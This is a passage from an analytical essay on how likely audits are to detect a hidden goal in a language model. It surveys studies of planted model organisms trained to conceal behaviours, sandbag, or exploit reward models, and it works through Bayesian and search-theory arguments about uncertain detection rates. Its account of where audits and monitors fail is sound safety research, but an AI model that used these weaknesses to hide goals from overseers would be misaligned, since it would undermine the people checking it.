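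Four audits with that agent that find nothing therefore almost rule out the first behaviour but leave the second about as likely as before. The auditors don't know which kind of behaviour they are looking for, so how much they can conclude from the average detection rate alone depends on how much the rates vary between behaviours.

### Comparing a model with its original

Some of the highest success rates on these models come from model diffing methods, which compare a model with the version from before anything was planted in it. The AuditBench agent does not have that earlier version. A developer that audits its own model will usually have it, but an outside auditor may not.

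The blog post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes one such method. The researchers subtract the original model's weights from the audited model's. They apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by strength, and keep only the strongest component of each difference. They hope this component carries the planted behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training not to confess, though they call the idea speculative. They ask the resulting model 15 questions, and GPT-5 makes ten guesses from the answers.

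This succeeds 85% to 98% of the time on document-trained models, but only 18% to 38% of the time on transcript-trained ones. In the running example, an 85% detection rate would leave a 0.013% chance of a hidden goal after four independent clean sweeps, which is lower than the auditors claim. The rates for transcript-trained models would leave a chance of 3.6% to 10%. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds the same split between documents and transcripts. It also introduces a method that amplifies the differences between the two models' scores for each possible next word. It reports that this method performs equally well and can work without the original model.

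The split is probably due in part to differences in what the models can report about themselves. Removing the training against confession helps only if the model can then describe its behaviour, and a model that learned from transcripts seldom can. The method also seems to rely on there being only one behaviour to find. The same researchers tried it on Anthropic's model with the 52 reward-model errors. When they kept only the strongest component, GPT-5 identified none of the errors. When they kept three components, it identified three errors and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

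Kocher and colleagues compare the two models' next-word scores on ordinary web text, rather than working with the weights, to list the words that fine-tuning has made more likely. On a model with planted biases, one pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. An auditor would still have to follow up these leads, so a third is not the rate at which an audit would report the biases.

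### Making a model reveal more

Auditors can also make a model easier to audit by training it further. Shenoy and colleagues used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train an introspection adapter, a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They then attached it to models that were not used to train it. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than six points. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their planted behaviour correctly at least once.

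The adapter's results on a copy of Anthropic's model matter more to someone looking for a hidden goal. Across 100 questions, the model's answers described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. But no answer described the objective that explained those behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. This result counts as a detection only if the auditors would have worked out the objective from the behaviours.

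Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on the two underperforming models from the sandbagging game. These models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not underperforming. If an auditor treated each answer as a sweep, an answer that described no deliberate underperformance would multiply the odds of a hidden goal by 0.67/0.842, or 0.80. An auditor who ignored the false alarms would multiply them by 0.67.

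In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the audited model's answers to everyday requests. The copy picks up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. An AI auditor shown three randomly chosen answers to probing questions named at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of draws from the copies, compared with 38% from the audited models. These figures are for document-trained models with the milder training against confession. The gains were much smaller with KTO models.

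Prasanna and colleagues checked for false alarms by training a copy to imitate a model with nothing planted in it. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of its answers. For the other two, self-promotion and emotional bonding, the rate reached 16.5%. So the false-alarm rate f, like d, depends on which goal the auditors are looking for, and a single value for the whole audit can hide these differences.

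An auditing agent can miss even a trivial preference if the model seldom shows it. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained small models to favour either owls or the soft drink Fanta, and chose versions that expressed the preference only when the topic came up. The AuditBench agent found the owl preference in 13% of 30 sessions and the Fanta preference in 17%. The researchers then trained a very small add-on that made the original model imitate the suspect one. Because the add-on has too little capacity to learn much else, it exaggerates the preference, and the agent's success rates rose to 30% for owls and 67% for Fanta.

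Petri did better on the same models. Its rates were 37% and 33% without the add-on, and 70% and 100% with it. But Talaei and colleagues had rewritten its instructions to look for preferences of this kind. Auditors who don't know what kind of goal to look for cannot assume they would achieve the same rates.

Another method requires the auditors to have a specific behaviour in mind. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small part of its parameters change. A model that already has the hidden behaviour learns to show it more fully than one that does not. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues chose models that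 clearly showed those behaviours and did not test the method in a realistic audit. Their result suggests a high d for a goal the auditors have already thought of, but gives no rate for an open-ended search.

An open-ended comparison can find real differences between two models and still miss the planted one. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions two models and reports how they differ. The researchers gave the agent a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, along with the original model. The agent noticed that the trained model wrote shorter, plainer answers and was less inclined to mention that it was an AI, but it did not find the planted assumption. The researchers attribute the miss to the trained model's many side effects.

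The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models, but this doesn't show that its false-alarm rate f is low. Further training changes even an innocent model in many harmless ways, so measuring f would require innocent models that have had comparable training.

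## Why might the rate for a real hidden goal be lower?

The success rates reported so far come from particular auditors searching for planted goals. To use one of these rates as d, the auditors in the running example must assume that their sweeps of their own model would succeed about as often. The sweeps would probably succeed less often, although there are a few reasons to expect the opposite.

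### What a handful of successes supports

If a method finds the planted goal in three tries out of three, the observed rate is 100%, but d could be much lower. The chance of three successes in a row is d³, which equals 5% when d is about 0.37. This value is the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on d. Bounds calculated this way would exceed the true d at most 5% of the time.

One miss in four tries lowers the bound considerably, to about 0.25, because the chance of at least three finds, 4d³(1 − d) + d⁴, is about 0.05 when d is 0.25. For k finds in m tries, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the bound as a quantile (here 5%) of a Beta distribution with parameters k and m − k + 1.

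The more familiar error bars, based on the central limit theorem, fail badly with so little data. After three successes in three tries, their width is zero, as if d were certainly 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The exact method is safer, although it often gives a wider interval than necessary.

The last column of the table applies each lower bound to the running example, with its 20% prior and four clean sweeps.

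| Finds | Observed rate | Lower bound for d | Probability of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.25 | 7.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.37 | 3.8% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.59% |
| 11 of 14 | 79% | 0.53 | 1.2% |
| 14 of 16 | 88% | 0.66 | 0.35% |
| 14 of 14 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.03% |

In Anthropic's auditing game, three of the four human teams succeeded, and the researcher who picked out the saboteurs succeeded three times out of three. Neither record supports the claim "under 1%", which needs a d of at least 0.55. Six finds in six tries would support that claim, but a method would need fourteen in fourteen to support the auditors' 0.8.

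The bound also depends on what varied between the tries. Anthropic's four teams all audited the same model, so their results are evidence about whether another team would find that goal. *AuditBench* has a similar limitation, because it has 896 runs per configuration but only 14 behaviours. If a method always found 11 of them and never found the other three, the lower bound on its chance of finding a fifteenth would be 0.53, however many times the researchers repeated the runs. That bound holds only if the fifteenth is a random draw from the same pool.

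An estimate from a small sample can be too high or too low, so the true d may well be above the bound. The other problems with measured rates mostly make them too high.

### A list of guesses and a grader who knows the answer

The *AuditBench* agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, but an auditor of a real model has to decide which guesses are worth reporting. An AI model that is given the true description grades the agent's guesses, and it is fairly strict because Sheshadri and colleagues instruct it to reject vague ones.

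With the best tool, the agent's list of ten guesses includes the right answer 58% of the time, but the auditors still have to recognise it. If they recognise it half the time it appears, d is 0.29, and the chance of a hidden goal after four clean sweeps is 6.0% instead of 0.77%. If they pick one of the ten guesses at random, d is about 0.06 and the chance is 16%. To keep d at 0.55, they would have to recognise the right guess 95% of the time it appears. Reporting all ten guesses would remove the need to choose, but then no model would ever pass a sweep.

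The agent's instructions ask it to record, for each guess on its list, the suspected trigger, quotations from the model, similar cases that did not set off the behaviour, and its remaining doubts. An auditor with that file should do much better than chance, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure how much better.

The agent also has information that a real auditor lacks. Its instructions state that somebody has planted a behaviour and that it should keep searching even when it is certain of an answer. They also encourage it to keep weak candidates and finish with close to ten. The helper model that writes prompts for the best tools is also told that the behaviour relates to general AI safety concerns and is not toxic. A released model may have no hidden goal, so someone auditing it would have good reason to stop after a few days of finding nothing.

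### Planting a goal leaves traces

Researchers usually plant a goal through narrow fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on text about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this makes the subject surprisingly easy to discover. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the opening words of 10,000 unrelated web passages and averaged the difference between their activations. They then translated that average into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the average made the model answer with baking instructions.

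Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent that could ask the two models five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. Agents without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. In the running example, the chance of a hidden goal after four clean sweeps would be 0.002% if d were 0.91 and 3.3% if d were 0.39.

The researchers suspect overfitting. Every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject slightly active whatever the text is about. When they removed this constant signal, the models did worse on the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text.

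If that is the cause, more varied training should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject made a large difference. When there were equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming only the subject. The mixture also weakened the planted beliefs, most clearly in one small Llama model, so the agents sometimes had less to find. But Minder and colleagues also examined models after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and found little or no trace of that training. A real hidden goal that emerged from broad training might be just as hard to detect from such traces.

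*AuditBench* fits this pattern. Half of its training transcripts were ordinary conversations, whereas all its training documents described the planted behaviour, and audits succeed much more often on the models trained on documents. The two kinds of training differ in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may explain only part of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely.

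How easily a tool can read a planted behaviour also depends on how the model learned it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show the same quirk equally often but learned it through different training methods or data, and finds large differences in readability. Mixing the quirk into the model's general training, which is more realistic than adding it at the end, seemed to make it harder to read, although there was one counterexample with the logit lens.

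Something similar happened when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Anthropic's auditing game for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents about errors in reward models, but started from Llama and trained it differently. When Anthropic's researchers had the original model continue a passage about "the assistant", 11.4% of samples revealed information about the errors. At that rate, a hundred independent samples would almost certainly include a revealing one. On the rebuilt model the rate was close to zero. An auditor who took d from the original would therefore have greatly overestimated it for the copy, although both models had learned the same objective.

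### A tool can work when its user does not

Many demonstrations of interpretability tools show that a tool's output contains the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether that is enough for an auditor to find it. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and asked an AI judge, which knew the planted behaviour, whether the output would lead an auditor who didn't know the behaviour towards it. Then they gave the same tools to the auditing agent. Tools that the judge rated highly often failed to help the agent, and the researchers offer three reasons for this "tool-to-agent gap".

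One reason is that agents don't use good tools enough. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent would often try a tool five to ten times, then go back to ordinary conversation. When it could dictate the opening of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The problem was worst with text completion. Some behaviours in document-trained models come out reliably when a helper model writes the passages to be completed, but an agent that had to write its own found them in only about 15% of runs. If d is 0.15, four clean sweeps leave an 11.5% chance of a hidden goal.

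Noisy tools also take time away from better lines of inquiry. Conversation alone does fairly well on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. On these models, access to Petri's summaries lowered the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points, and access to the steering vector meant to make the model honest lowered it by 11.

The last reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour. One *AuditBench* model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. A judge who already knows the answer would not make that mistake, so the judge's success rate is too high to use as d.

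### Tuning the tools on the test models

People naturally choose settings for an interpretability tool that work on the models they have. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs using 12 of their 56 models. They varied how strongly to steer, how coherent a group of sparse-autoencoder features had to be, and how far the logit lens had to differ from the model's final output. They then compared how much evidence of the planted behaviours each value gave. They chose a steering strength below those that gave the most evidence, because stronger steering made the answers less coherent.

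Those 12 models covered six of the 14 behaviours. The six included opposition to AI regulation, on which the interpretability tools did so well, but not Contextual Optimism, on which none of the tools helped. Tuning would produce this contrast, but two cases prove little, and the tools may have failed on Contextual Optimism for other reasons. The other 44 models are also an imperfect check, because they have the same base model and came from the same training process.

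In Anthropic's auditing game, the tool was even closer to the target, because the teams used a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about reward-model errors. The researchers who rebuilt the model used a standard sparse autoencoder and found a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors. But they found it with prompts from the data that had taught the model to exploit them, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

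Choosing the best tool after seeing the results can also make the estimated rate too high. Suppose 13 configurations all have a true success rate of 0.5 on some model, and researchers run each one 16 times. About three times in four, the best configuration will succeed in at least 11 runs, or 69%, by luck. With a d of 0.69, four sweeps that find nothing would leave a 0.24% chance of a hidden goal, but with the true rate of 0.5, the chance is 1.5%. This bias is much smaller for averages over hundreds of runs than for results on single models.

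### Looking for something nobody has described

A method that works on known kinds of hidden behaviour may fail on a kind its designers did not consider. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this in *Unknown Unknowns* for hidden intentions, their term for covert agendas in a model's answers, such as promoting a product or stirring up fear. Their detectors read only the text of conversations, so the study concerns behavioural auditing and not interpretability.

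They defined ten categories and used small language models to write answers to 4,000 prompts, half of them with a hidden intention. They first tried simple classifiers trained on numerical representations of the text. When an intention appeared in a context new to the classifiers, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell below 0.15 for several categories.

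The researchers then used large language models as judges. They gave the judge the category to look for in one setting, the definitions of all ten categories in another, and only a general instruction to look for manipulation in a third. The table gives the share of hidden intentions each judge missed, then the share of harmless answers it flagged.

| Judge | Knows the category | Has all ten definitions | General instruction only |
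|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12%, 10% | 9%, 29% | 20%, 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18%, 11% | 18%, 21% | 27%, 10% |
| o3 | 22%, 10% | 33%, 13% | 52%, 3% |

All three judges missed more hidden intentions when they had only the general instruction. For o3, the probability of detecting one fell from 0.78 to 0.48. When o3 finds no hidden intention in an answer, the odds that the answer contains one should fall to 24% of their previous value if o3 was given the category, but only to 54% if it was not. With the general instruction, the newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more hidden intentions.

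These rates are for single answers. An audit would cover many, which gives auditors more chances to catch a hidden intention but also produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a thousand harmless answers produce about a hundred flags. When hidden intentions are rare, a larger share of the flags are wrong. For excessive caution, one of the ten categories, 82% of GPT-4.1's flags were right when half the answers were examples of it. If only 5% were, about 19% of the flags would be right at the same error rates. Auditors facing so many false alarms will be tempted to raise their threshold for reporting, which lowers d.

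Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case because the intentions were overt and each appeared in a single answer. The *AuditBench* agent had a harder task because it didn't know which behaviour to look for, but the people who built its tools also chose the 14 behaviours. A model may also conceal a goal from the detection method itself, in which case success on models that don't do this is a poor guide to d.

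### Reasons to expect a higher rate

Real auditors may be much better than the ones in these experiments. The *AuditBench* agent runs on a small model and has a limited budget. Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the agent and its tools to raise the success rates. In the study by Minder and colleagues, agents that could ask more questions earned better grades. A developer with a serious suspicion could spend far more on one model than researchers can on each of several hundred runs.

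A developer can also search the training data, as Anthropic's three successful teams did. But in that game, the data included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. A goal that emerged from millions of rewarded answers might have no document describing it, so searching the data would help less.

The planted behaviours may also be unusually well hidden, because the *AuditBench* models were trained not to confess to them. Before that training, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. A developer would not normally train a model to deny its goals, so a real goal could be easier to draw out. However, a goal that a model readily admits is not hidden, so this argument applies only to goals that a model still conceals, but less thoroughly than these models do.

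A real goal might also leave more evidence than a planted one. A goal that develops over a long period of training might influence many kinds of behaviour, whereas some planted behaviours appear only with one kind of user. This is plausible but hard to test without a real example.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. The paper studied 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as when to buy a car. That training had also taught the models to answer only yes or no and made them worse at ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues trained new versions with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, and these stayed closer to the base model. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the more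 the logit lens tended to help an agent work out its rule.

They found the same relationship in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where general knowledge and success with the logit lens had a correlation of 0.76. If this holds for large models, the logit lens may reveal a real goal in a capable model more easily than a planted goal in a damaged one. But the models had only one or two billion parameters, and the correlation does not show what caused what. Wang and colleagues also agree with Minder and colleagues that careless planting can leave obvious traces, so testing on a badly made model organism may give an estimate of d that is too high for one tool and too low for another.

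### Direction and size

No single correction turns a measured rate into d, because the errors depend on the goal. If the goal shows in everyday answers, such as flattering users, a stronger investigator could well detect it more often than the measured rate suggests. If the goal arose from broad training and appears only in rare situations, most of the evidence suggests that d is lower than the measured rate, and the rebuilt Anthropic model shows that it can fall almost to zero. In that case, the posterior would stay close to the 20% prior.

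The best *AuditBench* tool has a rate of 0.58, and the "under 1%" conclusion needs 0.55, so losing one find in twenty is enough to invalidate it. Investigators could lose that many just by failing to recognize some correct guesses. To justify the 0.8 that the auditors assumed, an investigator would have to cut the *AuditBench* agent's share of misses from 42% to 20%. Anthropic's researchers achieved a proportionally smaller reduction, from about 87% to 58%, by pooling many investigations of one model.

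The auditors therefore have no good basis for using 0.8 when they don't know what kind of goal they are looking for. To measure the rate directly, they would need models that had developed hidden goals without anyone planting them, and a way to find out what those goals were without relying on the audit. The nearest substitute is known misses in audits of released models.

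## What changes if the detection probability is treated as uncertain?

The tests on planted goals do not support a single value for the detection probability, d, so auditors have good reason to spread their belief over many values. They can still calculate a posterior, but if they average d first and put the result into the formula, they will be too confident that the model has no hidden goal. In the running example, using an average d of 0.8 in this way gives a 0.04% probability of a hidden goal. The correct calculation gives 0.36% for one plausible distribution with that average and 0.94% for another.

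What the auditors need to average is the chance of a miss. If a goal is present and they know d, the chance that n sweeps all miss it is (1 − d)^n. If they don't know d, the chance is the average of (1 − d)^n over the possible values of d, with each value weighted by its probability. Writing E for this weighted average, and still assuming no false alarms,

odds after = odds before × E[(1 − d)^n].

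Suppose the auditors think d is either 0.95 or 0.65, with equal probability, so that the average is 0.8. The chance that four sweeps all miss a goal is about six in a million if d is 0.95 and 1.5% if d is 0.65. The average chance is 0.75%, nearly five times the 0.16% that the auditors get from a d of 0.8. Almost all of that 0.75% comes from the lower value of d, and the higher value cannot offset it because the chance of a miss cannot fall below zero.

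### Why the average overstates absence

The same thing happens with any distribution because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines. For two or more sweeps, (1 − d)^n is convex between d = 0 and d = 1 because its second derivative, n(n − 1)(1 − d)^(n − 2), is never negative there.

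The proof is short. Write m for the average of d, and draw the tangent to the curve at m. The curve lies on or above it, so

(1 − d)^n ≥ (1 − m)^n − n(1 − m)^(n − 1)(d − m).

Now average both sides over d. The average of d − m is zero, so the last term disappears and leaves

E[(1 − d)^n] ≥ (1 − m)^n.

The left side is the correct multiplier for the odds, and the right side is what auditors get by using the average of d. They are equal for a single sweep, because the curve is then a straight line, and also when the auditors are certain of d. In every other case the right side is too small, so the auditors overstate the probability that the goal is absent. For two sweeps, the difference equals the variance of d.

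This argument assumes that all the sweeps share the same unknown d. If d instead varied randomly and independently between sweeps, using its average would be correct. Auditors who repeat one method on one model have little reason to expect such independence. If the method's prompts don't contain a behaviour's trigger, the trigger will be missing from every sweep. Hall (1976) allows for both cases, and for others between them, in a problem about searching for an object hidden in one of several boxes. Hall treats the chance of overlooking the object as a random variable for each search of each box, and finds conditions on how these chances vary together that make a particular search rule the cheapest.

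Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, f, has the opposite effect. The denominator of the multiplier becomes E[(1 − f)^n], and auditors who simply insert the average f will make it too small. They will then be less confident than they should be that the model has no hidden goal.

Differences in how easily goals are detected matter in the same way as doubts about the method. Suppose an auditor thinks that a hidden goal, if there is one, is equally likely to be the animal-welfare behaviour, which the *AuditBench* agent almost always finds, or the opposition to AI regulation, which it almost never finds. Using the average detection rate of 0.5 gives a 1.5% chance of a hidden goal after four clean sweeps. The correct figure is 8.8%, because four sweeps all miss the second behaviour 77% of the time.

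### A Beta distribution for d

For a distribution over all the values from 0 to 1, statisticians often use the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like counts of past finds and misses, and its mean is a/(a + b). Its density is proportional to d^(a − 1)(1 − d)^(b − 1). Multiplying this by (1 − d)^n simply adds n to b, which is why the average has an exact formula:

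E[(1 − d)^n] = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

Beta(4, 1) has a mean of 0.8. For four sweeps, it gives

1/5 × 2/6 × 3/7 × 4/8 = 0.0143.

Using the average detection probability gives a multiplier of 0.0016, but the correct multiplier is about nine times as large. The correct multiplier leaves a 0.36% chance of a hidden goal, or about one in 280, whereas the auditors reported one in 2,500.

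Under Beta(4, 1), there is only a 6% chance that d is below 0.5. Beta(1.6, 0.4) has the same mean but is wider, with a 13% chance that d is below 0.5 and a 38% chance that it is above 0.95. Its multiplier for four sweeps is 0.0381, which leaves a 0.94% chance of a hidden goal, so the claim "under 1%" is still true, but barely.

The table compares the probability of a hidden goal under the three assumptions, starting from the 20% prior.

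| Clean sweeps | d certainly 0.8 | Beta(4, 1) | Beta(1.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.36% | 0.94% |
| 8 | 0.00006% | 0.05% | 0.35% |
| 16 | less than 0.000000001% | 0.005% | 0.12% |

When d is certain, every clean sweep divides the odds by five, but when d is uncertain, each one divides them by less than the one before. For Beta(4, 1), the multiplier on the odds after n clean sweeps is 24/[(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)], which is close to 24/n⁴ when n is large. For any Beta(a, b) distribution, the multiplier eventually falls in proportion to 1/n^a, much more slowly than the exponential decline when d is certain. Doubling an already long series of clean sweeps divides the odds by about 16 under Beta(4, 1), but by only about 3 under Beta(1.6, 0.4). To justify the 0.04% they already report, the auditors would need nine clean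 sweeps under Beta(4, 1) and 34 under Beta(1.6, 0.4).

The effect can also be expressed as the constant d that would give the same multiplier. For four sweeps, this constant is 0.65 under Beta(4, 1) and 0.56 under Beta(1.6, 0.4), barely above the break-even value of 0.55 for "under 1%". It falls as the sweeps continue, reaching 0.54 after eight sweeps under Beta(4, 1).

### What auditors learn about d from clean sweeps

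Each clean sweep reduces the odds of a hidden goal by a smaller factor than the last because, if a goal is there, every miss is evidence that the method is bad at finding it. After n misses, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n). Four misses turn Beta(4, 1) into Beta(4, 5), and the expected d falls from 0.8 to 0.44. A fifth clean sweep then multiplies the odds by 0.56, which lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 0.36% to 0.20%. If d were fixed at 0.8, the fifth sweep would multiply the odds by 0.2. If the prior is Beta(1.6, 0.4) instead, the expected d falls to 0.27 after four misses, so a fifth clean sweep multiplies the odds by 0.73.

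These lower values of d apply only if a goal is present. If there is no goal, clean sweeps are certain whatever d is, so the auditors learn nothing about their method. Since they are now almost sure that there is no goal, their overall estimate of d has hardly changed, going from 0.8 to 0.799 under Beta(4, 1). Using 0.799 for the fifth sweep would be a mistake, because Bayes' rule uses the expected d for a goal that four sweeps have already missed, which is 0.44.

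This can change what the auditors should do next. Suppose they have a second method with an average d of only 0.5, and its failures are unrelated to those of the first. A clean sweep with the second method would multiply the odds by 0.5, compared with 0.56 for a fifth sweep with the first, so the second method is now the better choice even though its average d is lower. But two methods may well miss the same goals, for instance if both use prompts that never trigger the behaviour, so the auditors would need some reason to think the failures are unrelated.

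### Sensors of unknown quality

People who search for wrecks have known about this problem for decades. *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Kishi and Tatsuno, 1981) traces the lesson to the 1968 search for the American submarine Scorpion. One memo from that search was titled *Revising Estimated Sensor Effectiveness as a Result of Unsuccessful Search*. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpions* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) reports that analysts on the scene frequently calculated how effective the search had been in each place and updated their map of where the wreck might be.

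Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, worked out the mathematics for a target that doesn't move. Sweep width measures how wide a strip a sensor effectively covers as it travels. They assumed that it was fixed but unknown, like the auditors' d, which is the same in every sweep. In the standard formula, the probability of detecting a target with search effort z is 1 − e^(−Kz), where K depends on the sensor. The 1972 paper made K a random variable, as Richardson (1986) explains in the survey *Search Theory*.

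For most of their results, Richardson and Belkin gave the sweep width a gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown positive number. If K has a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate β, the average chance of a miss is

E[e^(−Kz)] = (1 + z/β)^(−λ).

Here too, averaging turns an exponential into a power law.

Kishi and Tatsuno apply the same idea to a problem closer to an audit, in which the object may not be in the area. The searcher stops when the probability that it is there falls to a chosen level. With the audit's 20% prior and a λ of 2, their formula requires about 2.5 times as much searching to reach a target of 1% as it would if K were known to equal its average, and more than five times as much to reach 0.1%. In a later paper, *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982), they prove that if the object is there, the sensor's expected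 capability never rises while the search continues without success. The auditors' expected d falls from 0.8 to 0.44 for the same reason.

Uncertainty about the sensor also affects where to search. If the target's position follows a bell-shaped distribution, the best plan begins at the centre and spreads outwards, while continuing to search the middle. Greater uncertainty about the sweep width, with the same average, makes the plan spread faster at first, and more slowly only after the search has gone on unsuccessfully for some time. *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans* (Belkin, 1975) corrects Richardson and Belkin's unqualified claim that greater uncertainty slows the spread.

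The audit has a similar reversal. If a goal is present and d is certainly 0.8, the second sweep has a 16% chance of being the first to find it. Under Beta(4, 1), the chance is only 13%, because a miss on the first sweep suggests that the method is poor. For the third sweep, the chance is 3.2% with d fixed and 3.8% under Beta(4, 1), and for the fifth, the chances are 0.13% and 0.63%. Uncertainty about d makes a clean late sweep weaker evidence of absence, but it also makes a late sweep more likely to be the first to find a goal.

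Kishi and Tatsuno also suggest a way to learn about the sensor during the search. The searcher first scatters dummies that give off the same signal as the object, then counts how often the sensor detects them. In one example, the standard deviation of the sensor's capability is about 70% of its mean, and the searcher wants a 99.9% chance of finding the object if it is there. Using a dummy then cuts the average search time to about a third. If the searcher knows the sensor's capability fairly well, or can accept a lower chance of success, a dummy makes little difference or slows the search slightly.

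Auditors could do the equivalent by planting a goal in a copy of the model and searching the copy with the same method. This would give them information about d that they can't get from searches of the original that find nothing. But the planted goal has to leave the same traces as a real one, and planted goals often leave clearer traces than a real one might.

### The failed searches for Air France 447

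The search for Air France 447 shows what can happen when a single detection probability represents an uncertainty that several searches share. Stone and colleagues gave the failed acoustic search a detection probability of 0.77, a weighted average of two cases. In both, each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and a working beacon had a 0.9 chance of being heard. If the beacons survived independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that they shared the same fate, it was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The team gave the second case three times the weight of the first.

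That average is enough for a single search, but not for two. On the team's figures, there was a 16% chance that both beacons were dead before anyone listened for them. If the wreck was in range and the ships heard nothing, that chance should rise to 70%. If the ships had then repeated the search while the batteries lasted, they would have had only about a 27% chance of hearing a beacon, even if the sensors' own misses were independent.

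This may have affected the team's map. Stone and colleagues write that they checked each ship's path separately and multiplied a possible position's probability by 0.23 if the path came within range of it. If they did this for every path, the probability of a position near two paths would have been multiplied by 0.23², or 0.05. Accounting for dead beacons, which would be silent on both passes, gives a multiplier of 0.17, about three times as large.

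The team was more cautious about the surface search, in which aircraft and ships had looked for debris for almost six days before finding any. For each possible crash site, it calculated the chance, q, that every flight leg and every ship would miss the debris, treating the legs as independent. On those assumptions, such a failure seemed unlikely. The team therefore allowed a 0.7 chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, and used 0.7 + 0.3q as the multiplier. Additional flight legs could bring q close to zero, but they could not bring the multiplier below 0.7.

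In effect, the team used the failed search to lower its estimate of d. It could do this with some confidence because it assumed the wreck was within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Auditors cannot assume that a hidden goal exists. If their prior that one exists is 20%, its absence is from the start the more likely explanation for sweeps that find nothing.

The team had doubts about the beacons that the 0.77 did not fully reflect, but it made no comparable allowance for them. Instead, it drew a second map that assumed both beacons had failed. Stone and colleagues later concluded that they should have used a joint distribution for beacon failure and the wreck's position, which would have given a probability to each combination of the two. Adding up the probabilities for each position would have produced a single map. To draw it, the team would have had to estimate the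 probability of a double failure. With an estimate of 50%, and its other estimates unchanged, the multiplier for the area the ships had covered would have been 0.54 instead of 0.23. The Beta calculation for the audit also uses a joint distribution, of d and the presence of a goal.

Welsh (2014) remarks in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the wreck would not have been found if the team had believed it could not be in an area that ships had already searched. That belief amounts to a detection probability of 1, which multiplies the area's probability by zero, so no later evidence can raise it. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) confirms that the failed acoustic search covered the wreck's position and adds that it would very probably have detected working beacons. Stone and colleagues had left the area some probability,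 and the 2011 search found the wreck there within a week.

### The distribution is also a guess

Nobody knows the right distribution for d, so the auditors have to guess a and b. But using a single value of 0.8 also assumes a distribution, one with all its probability at 0.8. Among distributions with a mean of 0.8, this one gives the most confident conclusion that the goal is absent. It is also hard to defend when success rates on planted goals range from 0 to 1.

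Auditors can set the parameters from tests on planted goals. If they start with Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of d as equally likely, and a method then finds k planted goals in m tries, their new distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + m − k). The researcher who identified all three saboteurs had k = 3 and m = 3, which gives Beta(4, 1). The 0.36% would therefore apply to an audit with the same method, provided that a real goal was as easy to find as the sabotage.

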